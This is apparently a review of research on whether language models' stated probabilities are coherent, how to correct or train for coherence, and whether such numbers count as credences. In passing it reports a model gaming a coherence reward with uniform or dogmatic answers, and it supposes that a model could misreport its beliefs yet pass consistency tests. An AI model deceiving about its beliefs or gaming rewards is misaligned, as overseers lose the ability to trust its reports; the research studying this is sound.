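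GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. The remaining arbitrage profit was about the size that rounding to four decimal places could produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the profit, but pairing less closely related events increased it. This suggests that seeing how events are related helps the model, and that an extra question can otherwise distract it.

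Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference between separate and shared conversations. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. The share of scenarios with a Dutch book was mostly above half in separate conversations, but it fell to one in 10 for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4 when they asked related questions in the same conversation.

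Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because errors between conversations could also come from sampling noise. The researchers drew answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted even tiny deviations as errors. The models in Potash's test largely avoided such errors when every prompt contained all the evidence, so the lack of a shared representation may matter most when models have to recall or judge the evidence themselves.

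As with GPT-5 in the election survey, answers within a conversation may be coherent only because the model can see its earlier ones. The questions about Donbass went from the lowest threshold to the highest, so to be coherent a model only had to make each answer no higher than the one before.

A model's answers can be coherent within each conversation but contradict each other across conversations. In separate sessions, Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who was not a Democrat would win. Suppose that, when asked both questions in one conversation, it kept its first answer and subtracted it from 100% to get the second. It would then give a Democrat a 50% chance if asked about the Democrat first, but 45% if asked about the alternative first. Either conversation would pass a coherence test because its two answers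 would add up to 100%.

Researchers could detect an order effect by asking the same questions in opposite orders, in two separate conversations, and comparing the answers for each event. They would need to repeat each order several times to distinguish the effect from sampling noise. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled the 14 questions in their joint prompt, so the model's coherence did not depend on one favorable order. But they measured the arbitrage profit within each prompt, and a profit near zero doesn't show that two orders would produce the same probabilities.

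## Making a model's probabilities coherent

Averaging a model's repeated answers does not remove incoherence that persists across them, so researchers have looked for other remedies, such as adjusting related answers together or changing the model's training.

### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

Suppose a model gives the three possible results of a match 60%, 40% and 30%, a total of 130%. Projection replaces these numbers with the nearest ones that some probability measure fits. If distance means the sum of the squared changes, the nearest coherent answers take ten points from each number, which leaves 50%, 30% and 20%. The average Brier score of the three forecasts then improves by 0.01, whichever result occurs:

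| What happens | Original answers | After projection | After dividing each answer by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| Second result | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.249 |
| Third result | 0.337 | 0.327 | 0.300 |

To see why, treat the three answers as a point in space, with one coordinate for each event. Each possible result is also a point, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first. The coherent answers are the weighted averages of these points, which form a flat triangle. The line from an incoherent point q to the nearest coherent point π meets the triangle at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

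|q − w|² = |q − π|² + |π − w|²

for every result w. The squared distance from the answers to w is their total Brier score, so projection improves the total by the squared distance moved, here 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. If π lies on the edge of the coherent set, the angle can be wider and the gain larger. Dragonevskiy shows that the argument also works when a researcher enforces only some of the logical links between events.

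*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves a similar result for every proper scoring rule, which is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually hold. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every outcome, and no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. But the right correction depends on the scoring rule. Dividing each answer by the total is more familiar than projection, but in the example it worsens the Brier score if the first result occurs.

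The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If three answers add up to 114%, as Jev's do on average, making them coherent would move each by less than five points and improve their average Brier score by only 0.002.

The guarantee also applies to the answers as a group, not to each one. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was right and projection makes it wrong.

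A better Brier score also does not always mean more correct answers. When Dragonevskiy projected a small model's probabilities for pairs of factual statements, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements paired with their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a true statement gets 60% in one wording and 30% in another. Projection gives both wordings 45%, which reduces the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605 but makes both answers wrong, when only one was wrong before.

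### Trading a model's answers against each other

Paleka and colleagues built a correction called ArbitrageForecaster from their market-maker score. The prices that earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit are themselves coherent, so they can replace the model's answers. To forecast a question, the program:

1. asks the model the question;
2. generates the linked questions for one check, such as the opposite of the original question;
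3. asks the model each linked question separately;
4. calculates the bettor's best prices and keeps the one for the original question;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for any further checks, giving the current forecast more weight as more answers go into it.

The program's forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program returns about 55% for the question but 65% for the first paraphrase, because it compares each with its own paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the program to its own output, up to four times. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that by 49. Even with GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, they estimated that one round would cost $0.02 per question and four rounds would cost $2,500.

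They therefore corrected for only a few checks. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores on the news questions, where lower is better. The expected-evidence version brought in four other events, one after another, and the other versions used four rounds:

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
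| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
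| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated that error but made the model worse on five other checks. This can happen because the program adjusts each event using only its opposite. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 30% and "A and B" 20%, which is coherent. It also gives "not A" 75% and the clumsier "not both A and B" only 60%. After one round of correction, A falls to 27% and "A and B" rises to 29%, which is incoherent because "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

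Accuracy also fell after the negation correction. The projection theorem allows this, because it covers all the linked questions together, but Paleka and colleagues scored only the original ones. The expected-evidence version improved on all ten checks and on accuracy. But it made the forecast depend on other relevant events, and telling the model to consider those events might have helped as much. Paleka and colleagues conclude that gains on one check don't reliably carry over to others.

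### Using the reasoning behind each forecast

When two probabilities conflict, the evidence behind them might show which one is wrong, though the numbers alone can't. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read the reasoning for a whole group of forecasts and revise them. They started with their incoherent GPT-5.1 forecaster.

For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, a series of broader and narrower events and, if suitable ones existed, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. Each group of related questions had about seven on average. Another model removed faulty groups, and the researchers checked 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no errors. The GPT-5.1 forecaster then searched the web and answered every question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.

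Next, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from April 2026, received the whole group with all the probabilities and reasons. For each question it predicted "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the token probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" added up to one, as the revised forecast. They trained this model to reduce three quantities with roughly equal weight:

- the Brier score on the original questions;
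- violations of the logical links within each group;
- the squared distance from the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities.

The questions came from ForecastBench, which regularly publishes new yes-or-no questions about future events. The training questions dated from March 2025 to February 2026. The test used questions published between May and July 2026, with 243 from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The two groups had equal weight, and the searches excluded articles published after a question's release.

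Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. It improved by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. The typical gap between 100% and the summed probabilities of an event and its opposite fell from 22 points to 7. For larger partitions, the gap fell from 47 points to 15. Violations of the rule that an event can't be more probable than a broader event containing it fell by 83%.

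Yuan and colleagues compared this with simpler corrections and with versions of their method that lacked one part. In the table, negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Brier score | Violations: opposites and partitions | Violations: broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training on logical links | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No reasoning in the prompt | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
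| Ten runs of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the links, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Yuan and colleagues improved both accuracy and coherence, but the gain in coherence doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. When they left the logical links out of training, the model was just as accurate. Forecasts that satisfied every link were less accurate than the full method's, and the last method in the table was less accurate than no correction at all. But removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy. The full method was more accurate and more coherent than a plain average of ten forecasts, though only the difference in coherence was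 statistically significant.

Projection improved the forecasts on the original questions only a little, apparently because the forecaster was less accurate on their opposites. A coherent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both, because any error in P(A) is equally large in P(not A). The GPT-5.1 forecaster scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites, so projection moved its better answers towards its worse ones. After the full correction, it scored 0.138 on the original questions and 0.141 on their opposites.

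Training for accuracy alone can make a model more coherent. Violations for opposites and partitions fell by half even without the training on logical links. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for good forecasts. This cut the model's inconsistency score by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, although negation got worse.

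The full method needs another model to write the linked questions, handles only a small group of them at a time, and does not account for links that involve conditional probabilities.

### Penalties that nobody needs to label

Andrews proposes adding penalties for incoherence to a model's training. The penalties are based on representation theorems, such as Savage's, which show that responses obey certain rules if and only if some set of probabilities, utilities or both could explain them. A researcher would generate problems by computer, collect the model's responses, and calculate how far the responses break the rules. This requires no human ratings or knowledge of the right answers. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that the penalties also cover sensitivity to wording.

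The penalty for incoherent stated probabilities is the arbitrage profit. Andrews proposes a different penalty for inconsistent choices between goods. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears, and when the prices swap, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that each basket is better than the other. The penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget.

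A third penalty tests probabilities and utilities together. Suppose the model spends its budget on tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry, and each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last. If it buys more rain tickets when both kinds cost the same, it must consider rain at least as likely as dry weather. If it also buys more dry tickets when they cost twice as much as rain tickets, it must consider dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, so no probability measure fits both choices.

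Andrews ran no training experiments, so it is unknown how well these penalties would work. The third penalty would also discourage ambiguity aversion, which Andrews notes some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. It would penalise Allais's choices too, even though an agent with coherent probabilities can make them. To permit ambiguity aversion, a researcher could base the penalty on a weaker standard, such as maxmin expected utility.

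### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained small models with a betting penalty. More text or a larger network may not be enough to make a model coherent, which Dragonevskiy illustrates with two authors who disagree about a claim. Suppose the author who believes the claim wrote 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones, and the other author wrote the rest. The best possible text predictor then gives the claim a probability of 70% in a formal context and 30% in an informal one, so a model that gets better at prediction moves closer to these conflicting figures. The argument applies to models trained only to predict text, and later training could change the result.

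The remedy combines the usual training on factual questions with two further terms:

loss = task loss + λ·(bettor's profit) + μ·(p − t)²,

where p is the model's probability for a statement, t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and λ and μ set the weights. The bettor could trade only on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in a Russian and an English question format.

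In a first experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dragonevskiy left out the squared-error term. The median profit from negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs became coherent with answers that no longer reflected the truth. Some answers became 50% for everything, and others became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the facts.

A model rewarded only for coherence can earn the reward with answers unrelated to whether the statements are true. It can answer 50% to everything, which satisfies the rules for negation and paraphrase but fails for a partition into three events, where the probabilities sum to 150%. It can also pick one imaginable state of the world and give 100% to everything true in it and 0% to everything else. These dogmatic answers obey every axiom, so no penalty for incoherence can correct them. The squared-error term penalizes both strategies, by 0.25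 on every statement for a constant 50% and by 1 for each confident mistake.

With this term, the median profit from negation over ten runs was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on facts. The average profit from the two question formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% of the facts-only models. When Dragonevskiy kept the squared-error term but removed the bettor, the two profits were 0.118 and 0.137, so the betting penalty accounts for much of the reduction in profit from negation and all of the reduction from question formats.

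The method was less stable with a 7-billion-parameter model. One of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, but four further runs with different weights did not show this drop. The statements also came from fixed templates, and Dragonevskiy has not tested whether the coherence extends to ordinary text.

### Rewards over regrouped questions

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tried a different reward on models that answer questions about images. Like Jev, these models return a probability for each option. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave 98% to "upper left" but only 31% to an option that combined "upper left" with "bottom right".

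Their method, CORE, asks each training question with its options in a new order, merged, split into groups, or with one removed or added. All versions share one target, which gives 70% weight to the untrained model's probabilities and 30% to the correct answer. A merged option's target is the sum of its parts. The model samples an answer a and receives the reward

log(target probability of a) − log(model's probability of a).

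The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the target. If the reward included only the target probability, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the option with the highest target probability. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that deliberately sharpens answers by rewarding agreement with the most common answer across paraphrases. This method suits a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it would push a forecasting model that answers "yes" in 60% of runs towards answering "yes" every time.

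On the smallest model, CORE reduced the average disagreement between an original question and its merged or split versions from 14.8 to 5.8 points, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.1%. The model's average probability for the top option hardly changed, so the lower disagreement didn't come from the model becoming less certain. Training only on correct answers brought similar accuracy (66.6%) but increased the disagreement to 19.3 points. CORE also reduced the disagreement without lowering accuracy in four larger models of up to 26 billion parameters.

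CORE raised accuracy to 64.3% even when Noh and colleagues removed the correct answers from the target. But their accuracy figure includes the regrouped questions, where an incoherent model can miss an answer it gets right in the original question. When they trained with CORE on a different set of images and questions, the disagreement still fell to 8.3 points, but accuracy rose only to 62.2%.

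## Whether the stated numbers count as credences

A credence is a degree of belief that guides an agent's judgments and choices. Calling a model's stated 70% a credence means claiming that the number reflects such a state. Training can make a model's stated probabilities coherent, for example by making them sum to 100%, but coherence isn't enough to support that claim, because a printed table of odds can also be coherent and has no beliefs.

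### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident, they mean it literally. They reject the reading that the phrase is shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about which word comes next. They also reject the reading that it is shorthand for a number that is useful because it is well calibrated. Many researchers want to train honest models and worry that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that the numbers don't reflect.

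Whether a language model has credences depends partly on what a credence is. On the behaviourist view, common in economics, credences are just the probabilities that fit an agent's choices, as in Savage's theorem. On the mentalist view, they are real states that help cause those choices. Keeling and Street interpret researchers as holding the mentalist view, because the evidence researchers cite is usually a model's reports or repeated answers rather than its choices.

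On that reading, Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because it learned to imitate people who report their confidence. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment, but so might learned patterns in text. Researchers can also train a small separate network, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity must carry information about truth, but the probe could be detecting desires that happen to line up with the truth, and what it detects need not come in degrees.

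Even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. A single stated number is one of many the model could have given. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of chance, but the results depend on the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose a model answers "yes" 75% of the time at temperature 1. The same network would answer "yes" 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 63% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution, but they add that we still lack an explanation of why those frequencies should match a credence.

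Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they attach to words while credences attach to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a rule for getting from one to the other. A researcher asks the model "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways to agree or disagree, and calculates

credence in p = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)].

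If a model gives 42% of the probability to "yes" and its equivalents, 28% to "no" and its equivalents, and 30% to everything else, ignoring the 30% gives a credence of 42/70, or 60%. Keeling and Street reject rules of this form because the other 30% may include "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to p, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases such as "I am certain" because they want to test whether a model uses them only when its credence is high, so they can't also use them to define the credence.

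This dispute affects how to read some of the test results. Qwen3.8's token probabilities often favoured "no" both when Li and colleagues asked whether a label applied and when they asked whether it did not. By Hofweber and colleagues' definition, the model had conflicting credences. Keeling and Street could answer that token probabilities measure credences poorly. The same model's stated probabilities conflicted much less, which supports their caution.

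### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether an incoherent language model is irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or whether norms of rationality don't apply to it, as they don't apply to a toaster.

Their answer depends on what makes a belief defective. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't one. The internal states of a model trained only on text serve to predict text, so a false picture of the world would be no defect if it helped with prediction. On this argument, the model has no beliefs, however detailed its picture is. Nor does it need to be coherent, since people contradict one another in writing and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the contradictions.

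If developers train a model further by rewarding truthful answers, truth becomes part of the standard that its internal states have to meet. Coherence norms then apply to the model, as they do to people, because making credences coherent can bring them closer to the truth whatever happens, as with projected forecasts. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect.

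Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Training that rewards accurate forecasts avoids this problem, because the forecasts are scored against what happens. The exemption for pure text predictors also covers few of the models that researchers usually test, since chat models have had further training. But when a chat model is incoherent, it is hard to tell whether it is failing to meet the standard of truth or succeeding at reproducing contradictory text. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction.

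In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give less weight to what a model was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than true belief, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps them. Predicting text might similarly require a model to track the truth. If so, researchers should look at the model's current internal states, and not only at its training objective.

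### Four criteria for a belief

Researchers can't pay a model for honest forecasts, but they can inspect and alter its internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that plays the role of a belief. They set four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation separates true from false claims where the model should know the answer | Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can coincide with truth on the test questions |
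| Coherence | It roughly obeys the axioms, covers combinations such as "A and B", and survives rephrasing | Many properties other than belief are coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Probes have found different patterns for positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce answers | The effect of a belief also depends on the model's aims |

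High accuracy alone can be misleading evidence that a probe detects beliefs. In an early study, probes seemed to detect beliefs because they classified more than 80% of statements correctly on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

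Information stored in a network counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that representation. When Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's internal confidence, they also changed how likely it was to answer. That is good evidence that the model uses its confidence, but the finding concerns confidence in its own answers, not the probability of an outside event such as an election result.

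A stated probability could fail these criteria even if something inside the model met them. Checking whether the model's choices follow the stated number is the closest thing to a test of use.

### Whether choices follow the stated probabilities

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes such a test with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated number is the belief behind the decision, the decision should add no information about the true diagnosis beyond what the number provides, and as the number rises, the model should move towards decisions better suited to a patient with the condition.

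The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and medical task, counting GPT-5's two reasoning levels as separate models. In all 16, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Higher probabilities clearly moved decisions in the right direction in nine combinations. The results for six more were compatible with this, but those for Llama on childhood fever were not.

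The models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the law of total probability. A model can therefore base its choices on a stated probability that conflicts with others it has stated. Passing these tests also would not prove that a model is sincere, because a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Smolin and Wilder found a closer match in more recent models. They inferred a hidden number for each case, and it predicted the most capable models' choices even in a subject and a type of decision that they had held back. GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold for acting was also close to the intended one, whether the prompt gave a target probability, the penalties for errors or the terms of a bet.

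Small models are much less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000. The model should therefore offer support if it puts the chance of a dropout at 100/(100 + 1,000) = 9.1% or more. The models acted against probabilities they had stated in the same reply. They also changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs, although the evidence stayed the same.

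Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep the probability it had given before seeing the payoffs and to choose the action that probability implied. The training never corrected these probabilities, but the models still became substantially more consistent, often on subjects and payoff descriptions that the training had left out. For a behaviourist, this kind of link between stated probabilities and actions is most of what it means to have a credence. A mentalist would also want to know whether the same internal state guides the model when nobody asks for a number.

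*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 people. The models steered a drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently a patient needed care, and divided money among investments. In each task they rated the risk from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive.

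Every model tended to be more cautious when its risk rating was higher. At similar ratings, Claude made the same decision more than 99% of the time, and Grok 4, the least consistent model, about 80%. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the least cautious model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

These results are good evidence of stable dispositions but weaker evidence of credences. A risk rating of 60 is not the probability of any particular event, so the axioms of probability do not apply to it. A dangerous scene could also raise the rating and encourage caution without either affecting the other. In the drone task, the models gave their rating only after the flight. A stronger test would change the model's belief about the danger without changing the scene.

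Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, reports an experiment in which choices and probabilities came apart. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose six times in a row between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The models saw the stock's result after each choice. After k gains in n rounds, the correct probability that the stock was good was

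1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ),

which is 75% after a single gain and 90% after two gains in a row. Before each choice, the models also looked at an unrelated picture and described the memories it brought to mind.

Models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures, such as one of a smiling athlete, than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. The choices were also poor given those probabilities. A good stock gains $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so the stock beats the bond only if it has more than an 80% chance of being good. With these odds, that should happen in about 21% of rounds, but the models chose the stock in 46%. A taste for risk could explain why they chose it so often, but not why the pictures affected their choices.

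Zheng concludes that a model can know the better option and still choose another. But in one of the checks, when the model was asked for a probability straight after seeing the picture, the picture shifted the stated probability too. In the main experiment, the model was asked after it had chosen and seen the stock's latest result. The stated probability may therefore have been stable because of when the question was asked, rather than because it expressed a firmer belief. The models also had to give their choice as a single word, which left no room for written reasoning. The gap between probability and choice was smaller in the GPT-5 models, the newest in the study.

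### Incoherence and approximate credences

If credences must by definition fit a probability measure, then neither incoherent models nor people have any. People's answers in the 2020 election survey were far less coherent than GPT-5's, but it would be odd to conclude that the respondents had no opinion about who would win.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat coherence as a matter of degree. Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence also allows a model to lean towards both a claim and its negation. In their view, this makes the model less rational, but it can still have credences.

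The arbitrage profit can measure how close a model's stated numbers are to coherent probabilities. A single probability measure fits GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts almost exactly, while Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts were about 20 percentage points from the nearest coherent set. If Mistral's stated probability is 50%, the nearest coherent probability could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A credence that vague can't explain a choice that depends on whether an event is more likely than not.

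A model can be so incoherent that it isn't useful to talk about its credences. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together. With other people, we have additional grounds for attributing beliefs because we share a biology and a culture with them. We lack those grounds with a model, so we have to rely more on whether its answers and choices fit together.

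If a model's answers scatter around a stable value, it may have a definite credence that it reports imprecisely. A single credence is harder to identify when the answer depends on the wording, as Gemini's did for a conflict between India and Pakistan. People's judgments also depend on wording, which is why support theory attaches them to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

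### Ambiguity aversion and sets of probabilities

Several models almost always choose urns with known odds, though the tests so far can't establish ambiguity aversion. If a better test established it, no single probability measure would fit the models' choices. The models could still have credences, because a belief might not be a single number.

An agent betting on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow may see no good reason to give black a probability of exactly 1/3, and may instead allow every probability from 1/6 to 1/2. Philosophers call such a set of probabilities an imprecise credence. If the agent then judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across this set, as in maxmin expected utility, it will make Ellsberg's choices. Defenders of this approach regard it as rational caution, since the agent doesn't rely on a precise number that its evidence doesn't support.

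Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent has a single probability measure and updates it by Bayes' rule, reply that an agent can give one number without hiding its ignorance, because the ignorance shows in how the number changes with evidence. Suppose someone gives 50% to heads on a fair coin and 50% to red from an urn of 100 red and black balls, with every mix equally likely, and so would take the same bets on either. Seeing one head leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%, but drawing one red ball and putting it back raises the probability of red on the next draw to 67%.

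A more serious Bayesian objection is that ambiguity-averse agents can be worse off, by their own standards, when they receive information. Take the agent with the range from 1/6 to 1/2, and let it choose between bet 3, which wins on red or yellow, and bet 4, which wins on black or yellow. Someone offers to tell it first whether the ball is yellow. The agent updates every measure in its set by Bayes' rule, and the worst-case chances of winning are:

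| What the agent knows | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the draw | 50% | 67% | Bet 4 |
| The ball is yellow | 100% | 100% | Either |
| The ball is not yellow | 40% | 33% | Bet 3 |

Before it hears anything, the agent prefers bet 4. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, and the agent will switch to bet 3 if it learns that the ball isn't. Accepting the information therefore amounts to taking bet 3. If the prize is $100 and the agent values each dollar equally, it would pay up to about $17 to avoid the information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser who updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose from free information.

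Information can even make an agent less certain no matter what the agent learns. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and an agent values it at 50 cents. An urn holds red and black balls, with the chance of drawing red somewhere between 20% and 80%. Someone tosses the coin, draws a ball, and reveals only whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as red, so its probability is now between 20% and 80%. If they don't match, heads is as likely as black, which has the same range. A maxmin agent will value the ticket at 20 cents either way.

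The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that consequences like these make it hard to defend Ellsberg's choices as rational.

The cautious agent can avoid this conflict in two ways, but each has a drawback. It could commit itself to bet 4 and ignore its later preference for bet 3. Or it could enlarge its set of probabilities until its plans and later choices agree. In the urn example, the enlarged set would combine any chance of yellow from 1/6 to 1/2 with any chance of black, given that the ball isn't yellow, from 1/3 to 3/5. The lowest chance of winning bet 4 would then be 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 ≈ 44%, while the lowest for bet 3 would stay at 50%. The agent would therefore choose bet 3 from the start and no longer make Ellsberg's choice between these bets.

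The objection is strong against an agent that has to keep learning and acting. But it concerns whether the agent's caution is rational, and an irrational agent can still have beliefs. Ambiguity aversion would at most show that a model's credences are ranges rather than single numbers. Its stated probability would then leave out the width of the range, which also affects how it bets.

Smolin and Wilder's results offer some indirect evidence about whether models have such ranges. Suppose a maxmin agent puts a patient's chance of kidney disease between 15% and 25%. It would refuse a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise, because in the worst case it expects 4 × 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.25 points. Now suppose the agent loses four points for missing a case and one for ordering an unnecessary test. Its worst expected loss is 0.85 points with a test and 4 × 0.25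 = 1 point without one, so it would order the test. An expected utility maximiser that values every point equally would treat the two problems alike.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, which could reflect a range of probabilities instead of risk aversion. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Predictions did not detectably improve with a second hidden number for each case, which could have represented the width of a range. This check could have missed a range that was equally wide in every case, because Smolin and Wilder estimated a separate threshold for each type of prompt. Even so, a single number seems to describe the strongest models' beliefs well in these cases.

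### Whose credences they would be

Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 answer questions about the 2020 election in the roles of 553 people. Its answers are easiest to understand as predictions of what each person would have said. GPT-5 could make these predictions well even if its own view of the election were quite different.

An instruction to answer as a cardiologist, by contrast, may lead a model to draw on more relevant knowledge. Bini and colleagues asked for a different way of choosing when they told models to think as a rational investor. If a probability shifts with the role, the model may therefore be using the evidence better, giving a different person's opinion, or just answering in a different manner.

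Smolin and Wilder suggest that a belief could belong to the trained network, to the network together with the text of one conversation, or to something in between, such as the network in a particular persona. They compared several lines of reasoning about the same case. Probabilities stated after one line of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after another, but probabilities stated after the same line as the decision generally predicted it better. So what we might call the model's belief seems to belong partly to the network and partly to the conversation.

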